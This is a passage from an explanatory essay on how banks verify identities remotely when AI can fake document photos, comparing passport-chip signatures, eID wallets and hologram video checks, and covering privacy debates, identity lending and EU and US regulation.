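2. The customer holds the passport against the phone, which reads the personal details, the portrait and a signed list of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a block of data, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.
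3. Software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.
4. Software verifies the issuing state's signature on the list. The state signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. A chain of certificates shows that the public key really belongs to that state.
5. If the passport supports it, the phone sends the chip a random number, and the chip answers using a secret key of its own. The chip never gives out this key, so a copy of its data on another chip can't answer.
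6. Software compares the portrait from the chip with a selfie or video of the customer.

A better image generator doesn't help a forger with step 4. ChatGPT can draw everything a camera sees on a passport, but the signature is a number computed with the state's private key, which a forger can't get by making a more realistic picture.

An eID wallet applies the same idea without the passport. The issuer establishes who the person is, then puts signed identity data in the wallet and ties it to a private key held in secure hardware. To identify a customer, a bank sends the wallet a request that names the bank and lists the data it wants. The customer approves with a PIN or fingerprint. The wallet then sends the data with the issuer's signature, and uses its private key to sign a random number the bank has just chosen.

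The issuer's signature shows that the data is genuine, and the signed random number shows that it comes from the right wallet and is not a replay of an old message. Because the issuer's signature covers a separate hash for each item, the customer can reveal a date of birth without revealing an address.

Both methods show that a state vouches for the data, which a photograph can't show. But not everyone can use them. Ordinary US driving licences don't have the required chip, and some phones can't read one. Das and colleagues consider chip checks unsuitable for many remote settings. A bank that accepted nothing else would turn away honest people who lack a suitable document or phone.

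The signature also doesn't show who is holding the passport. If a bank skips step 5, or the passport doesn't support it, data copied from a genuine chip will pass. Step 5 doesn't stop a relay attack, in which the attacker passes messages between the check and a real passport somewhere else, so every answer is correct. Das and colleagues say this attack works even with genuine chips.

The bank then depends on the face comparison in step 6. This is a problem for Musielak, who wrote that selfies and video were no safer than document photos. If he was right, an attacker with a stolen passport and face-swapping software could also pass a chip check. A wallet may not compare faces when a customer uses it, and then anyone with the phone and the PIN can pass.

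### Asking more of the picture

Firms that keep using images can ask for ones that are harder to fake. A hologram changes as the document tilts, so a check can require a video of the customer tilting the document. A printed copy shows the hologram from only one angle. Vinogradov adds that iridescent inks have a grainy glitter that digital rendering can't realistically reproduce.

There is little public data for testing hologram checks. Vinogradov describes MIDV-HOLO, the first public dataset for them, which has 300 videos based on 20 fictitious document designs. Its forgeries include copies without a hologram, copies with one drawn in editing software, and printed photographs of the "originals". These are all presentation attacks, in which a fake is shown to the camera, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a check would catch an injected video in which software had drawn the shimmer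 frame by frame.

Higher-resolution images would show the microtext and print texture that a blurry photo hides. Das and colleagues note that a flatbed scanner preserves microprinting, but few people opening an account on a phone have one nearby. A bank can instead reject blurry photos, but some honest customers will then give up.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has advised firms to strengthen these checks. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025) dates its paper to 18 September 2025. According to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs*, the regulator recommends that financial institutions:

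- check identity documents for tampering when customers sign up;
- use liveness checks that cover deepfakes;
- protect the customer's device against injection attacks;
- attack their own systems with simulated deepfakes.

The last recommendation would help most with the question Musielak raised, since almost nobody outside these firms knows how often their checks fail, but MAS's advice doesn't require them to publish the results.

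*Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a summary from Singapore's Ministry of Law for the dealers it regulates, also suggests verifying customers by phone or video call. Video calls are a doubtful safeguard, since the Chaos Computer Club fooled six video-identification services in 2022.

Singapore's banks also compare faces with trusted records. In September 2024, MAS and the banks' association announced that major retail banks would do this in riskier cases when a customer sets up a digital token, which the customer uses to prove their identity to the bank. The Free Press Journal's *Banks To Implement Singpass Face Verification To Enhance Protection Against Phishing Scams* explains that the system compares a face scan with national records. The customer doesn't show a passport, so a forged one is useless, but an attacker could still try to inject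 a video of the victim's face.

This is close to what Musielak wanted, since the bank relies on the state's data and uses the camera only to connect that data to a person. It also requires a national database of faces that banks can query. Many countries don't have one, and some of their citizens would not want one.

### The case against digital IDs

L33tz argues that alarm about AI-generated passports helps promote digital IDs that gather far more data than a passport does. One example is India's Aadhaar system, which records fingerprints and iris scans. Another is Sam Altman's Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove they are human and has faced lawsuits over its data collection. The EU's wallet can hold employment, education, social security and health records.

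Kenya's High Court ruled in January 2020 against collecting DNA for the country's digital ID scheme, although L33tz writes that the ID requires DNA samples. The comparison with the EU wallet also doesn't distinguish what a wallet can store from what a firm can see. A health record in the wallet reaches a bank only if the customer sends it.

Supporters of eID wallets can answer that photographs are worse for privacy. A customer who photographs a passport hands over everything on the page, and the firm may keep a copy that thieves can steal and reuse. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A wallet could confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing their name. The Portugal News' *European Digital Identity Wallet set to launch in 2027* (2026) describes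 the EU's wallet as voluntary and as giving people more control over the data they share.

This reply is strong for age checks but weaker for banks, because KYC rules require them to collect a customer's name and other details anyway. Even so, a customer with a wallet would not have to send the bank a reusable picture of their passport.

It also doesn't settle the worry about tracking. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. If a wallet shows two firms the same signed credential, they can compare the signatures and see that they share a customer, even if neither knows the customer's name. Issuers can instead supply batches of single-use credentials, but an issuer that keeps records could still help firms match them.

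L33tz also asks how governments would keep impostors from getting digital IDs, and gives the example of ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US government agencies. Its systems did not detect bogus accounts opened with fake driving licences that showed a suspect in a curly wig.

The example supports Musielak as well as L33tz. ID.me's system missed forged photo documents, the weakness Musielak complained about, and gave the impostor a digital identity that other organisations would trust. A wallet issued from a document photo and a selfie would have the same weakness, however good its cryptography. The issuer can avoid this by checking the document's chip or meeting the applicant, but meetings are a burden. L33tz quotes the journalist James Jackson, who needed three in-person appointments to get Germany's eID working.

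The remaining objection is that people could sell their digital IDs. CoinDesk reported in May 2023 that Worldcoin credentials were being sold on a black market in China. Tying a credential to a phone makes it hard to copy, but the owner can still hand over the phone.

### Real people with real documents

People can defeat both photograph and chip checks by selling or lending their identities, and criminals already use this method. In December 2024 iProov, which sells face verification, reported that a group in Latin America had collected genuine identity documents with matching face images. iProov thought people might have willingly supplied them for payment. The company benefits from alarm about such groups, and it didn't say how many accounts anyone had opened with the documents and images.

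Court cases are firmer evidence that people lend their identities to others. In November 2025 three Americans pleaded guilty to letting IT workers abroad use their identities to get remote jobs at US companies. The cases were part of a wider US crackdown on North Korean schemes. According to the US Justice Department, two of the three took drug tests for the workers. Employers ran these checks, not banks, but the problem is the same. Neither a sharper photograph nor a state's signature would have exposed the fraud, because the documents were genuine and belonged to the people who showed up.

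We don't know what share of identity fraud relies on paying real people to take part. That share will probably grow if document checks improve, because forgeries will stop working. But recruiting people is slower and riskier than making images, since each new identity needs a willing person who might later talk to the police, so better document checks would still make fraud harder. To catch the fraud that passes these checks, a bank has to watch what happens after the account opens, for example whether someone in another country starts using it.

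### What regulators require

EU law requires every member state to offer at least one eID wallet by 24 December 2026. Most, and perhaps all, will miss this deadline. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026. By May, three states had applied for official approval, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's information system authority (RIA).

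Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three countries had delivered a wallet. But in December the Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The two accounts may differ over whether an app counts as a wallet before it is certified.

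Germany will be slightly late, launching its wallet on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). EU law doesn't oblige banks to accept the wallets until December 2027. Twenty months after Musielak called eID wallets part of the only viable way forward, most Europeans therefore can't use the EU version to open a bank account. Some have older alternatives, such as Estonia's ID card and Mobile-ID, which RIA says will remain usable.

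The EU's money-laundering rules are changing in the way Musielak wanted, but more slowly. Banks currently follow European Banking Authority guidelines that have applied since October 2023. These allow photographs and video, but when no employee takes part in the identity check, they call for a liveness check and for images taken during the process.

According to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, the regulation will apply from 10 July 2027. It covers cryptocurrency firms as well as banks. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, has written the detailed standards. In its February 2026 consultation draft, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), AMLA said that firms "shall use" one of two methods for remote customers: an eID with a "substantial" or "high" assurance level,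 the upper two of the EU's three grades, or a qualified trust service, such as a certified electronic signature from a supervised provider.

That sentence alone would end photo-based checks for new customers, but the final draft appears to allow other methods too. The European Banking Authority's earlier version let firms use remote document checks when a customer couldn't reasonably provide an eID. *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) describes the final draft as covering documents, electronic credentials and "alternative digital onboarding methods".

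The European Banking Federation had asked that banks be allowed to keep their existing remote checks until the new eID tools were fully deployed, a reasonable request given that the wallets are late. AMLA published the final version of its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) on 30 September. The Commission still has to adopt the standards, and AMLA proposes that they apply six months after they enter into force.

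US rules give banks more discretion. Under the customer identification rule, a bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and must verify enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can use documents, other sources such as credit records, or both. A bank that relies on credit records alone isn't exposed to forged passports, but someone with stolen personal details may fool it.

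FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, warned banks in November 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate identity documents. The alert listed warning signs, such as a customer using a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, and recommended live verification by audio or video. It did not ban photographs or require chip checks. NIST wrote its guidelines on injection attacks for federal agencies, so banks can follow them but don't have to.

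In August 2025 the US Treasury also asked for public comments on using digital IDs to fight illicit finance in cryptocurrency services that don't hold customers' money, which L33tz takes as a sign of where policy is heading. FinCEN has since proposed new rules on customer checks. Díaz Santos (2026), in *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, argues that these proposals and AMLA's standards push banks to keep checking customers after they join. ThetaRay, which published the article on its site, sells software for this, but continued checks are the main defence against someone who passes the first identity check honestly and then sells the account.
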